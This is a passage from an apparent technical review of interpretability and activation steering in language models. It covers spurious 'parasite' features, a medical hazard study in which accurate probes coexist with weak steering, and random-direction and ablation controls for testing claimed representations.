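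They also created parasite features in real models. In Pythia 1B, a trained map linked the subject's gender to whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, they studied two-digit addition, where a 1 carries over to the tens if the last digits add up to more than 9. A trained intervention on this carry changed the model's answers by 10, as the theory predicted. But the same kind of map could be trained to change the answers by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent success. No carry in ordinary addition changes an answer by 7, for example, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry in this way.

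Removing the two dimensions found by the map lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The small drop may be real, but the model did not need these two dimensions to add correctly.

Sutter and colleagues' sentiment example is closest to the methods in the earlier sections. Llama had to label sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. They trained an intervention to connect entertainment with one label and food with the other. On held-out sentences, swapping in a sentence about the other topic made the experimenters' chosen label 37 times more probable relative to the other label. The topic steered the sentiment label, even though the adjectives should determine it.

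The objection continues a dispute about what counts as a genuine mechanism. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described interventions that combined an inactive direction with one the model does not normally activate. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that using inactive directions does not by itself make an explanation wrong, because real representations need not align exactly with the directions that later layers read. Sutter and colleagues accept that such overlap can be harmless, but they object that the intervention connects two directions that are unrelated in the model's own computation.

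How serious a problem this is for classifier steering depends on what the training optimises. The maps in *Parasite Features* were trained to produce particular outputs, so training reinforced any connection that produced them. A probe or mean difference is fitted only to labelled hidden states, so it can't search for such a connection. It can still pick one up by accident, for example if most of the positive texts are about entertainment. PPLM is more exposed because, before every token, it searches for changes that affect the output.

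### Accurate detection without reliable correction

Good detection does not guarantee good control. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. A linear probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazardous cases (45 per cent).

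Basu and colleagues tried to close this gap by adding the mean difference between the hazards the model had flagged and the ones it had missed to the last token's hidden state:

| Direction and strength | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Flagged hazards lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Mean difference, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

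At strength 5, the mean difference had a net gain of 10 cases, while the random direction had a net loss of 6. The chosen direction therefore had an effect that the random one did not, but even at strength 10 it left three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues conclude that this kind of intervention can fail to correct a model's errors even when the model encodes the task almost perfectly.

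The gap is probably smaller than it looks. AUROC measures ranking, whereas the share of hazards flagged depends on a threshold, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The program that scored the answers also relied on keywords and missed advice such as contacting the patient's doctor. A refined version counted 73 per cent of the hazards as flagged, or about 105 of the 144, up from 45 per cent. If those include the original 65, about half of the hazards first counted as missed had been flagged. Basu and colleagues argue that these scoring errors do not bias their estimates of steering's effect. But they used the same scores to build the steering direction, which may therefore partly reflect wording rather than recognition of danger.

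The probe may also have relied on differences in who wrote the cases. A single doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient messages. A classifier that identified only the source of each case would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The reported figure is much higher, so the probe must have detected more than the source, but some of its success could come from writing style.

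The study therefore shows only that one set of directions gave limited control over one task. The model may still have a usable representation of danger, and a better intervention might work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly treats reliable control as unsolved but not ruled out by the limits of current explanations.

### Controls that separate the claims

Comparison with random directions shows whether steering depends on the chosen direction or merely on disturbing the model. In another part of the medical study, Basu and colleagues suppressed 20 internal concepts related to the hazard in a model called Steerling-8B. The model then caught 17 of the 85 hazards it had missed, but missed 25 of the 47 it had flagged. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 flagged hazards, so the 17 corrections don't show that targeting hazard-related concepts helped.

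The random directions need to have equal side effects, not just equal length, because most of them barely affect the output. Matching their KL divergence on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, would make them a stricter control for claims about representation.

Ablation tests use. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the program replaces the hidden state with

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h - m)\, v$$

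where $m$ is the average component along $v$ in ordinary text. Setting the component to $m$ removes the differences between texts without pushing the hidden state to an unusual value, which setting it to zero might do. The test is most informative when performance falls on tasks that need the concept, stays the same on others, and falls much less when the program removes random directions. Repeating it at several layers makes it harder for the model to compensate with a copy of the information elsewhere.

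Testing in new contexts can show whether an effect depends on accidents of the training texts, but new vocabulary alone may not be enough. The parasite feature that linked food and entertainment to sentiment worked even on nouns and adjectives that were absent from its training data. A better test varies subject and sentiment independently. Swapping between two restaurant reviews with opposite opinions should change the sentiment label, while swapping between a restaurant review and a film review with the same opinion should not. A sentiment direction would pass both tests, and a subject direction would fail both.

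Showing that a representation is specific to one concept requires this kind of test for every plausible rival concept. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, studied language models that generate text by gradually refining all its tokens at once. They broke the activations down into thousands of features and selected those that best distinguished each attribute. The sets for sentiment, topic and style hardly overlapped. This small overlap makes it easier to steer the attributes separately, but it does not show that each feature has only one meaning. A feature chosen because it separates positive from negative film reviews could also respond to irony or the reviewer's age, and comparing the three sets would not reveal this.
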